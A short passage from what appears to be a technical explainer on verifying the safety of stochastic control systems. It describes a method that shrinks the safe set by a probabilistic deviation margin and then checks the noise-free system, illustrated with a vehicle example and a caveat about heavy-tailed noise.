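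The two analyses can also be combined. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) shrinks the safe set by a margin that the random deviation is unlikely to exceed, then uses any worst-case tool to check that the noise-free system stays inside the smaller set. In the example, the vehicle stays within 0.262 metres of its noise-free path for a whole minute with probability at least 99 percent. The tool therefore only has to prove that the noise-free path stays within 0.038 metres of the line, which is trivial for a vehicle that starts on it. The method requires disturbances whose tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's, so it doesn't cover sensor noise with heavier tails.
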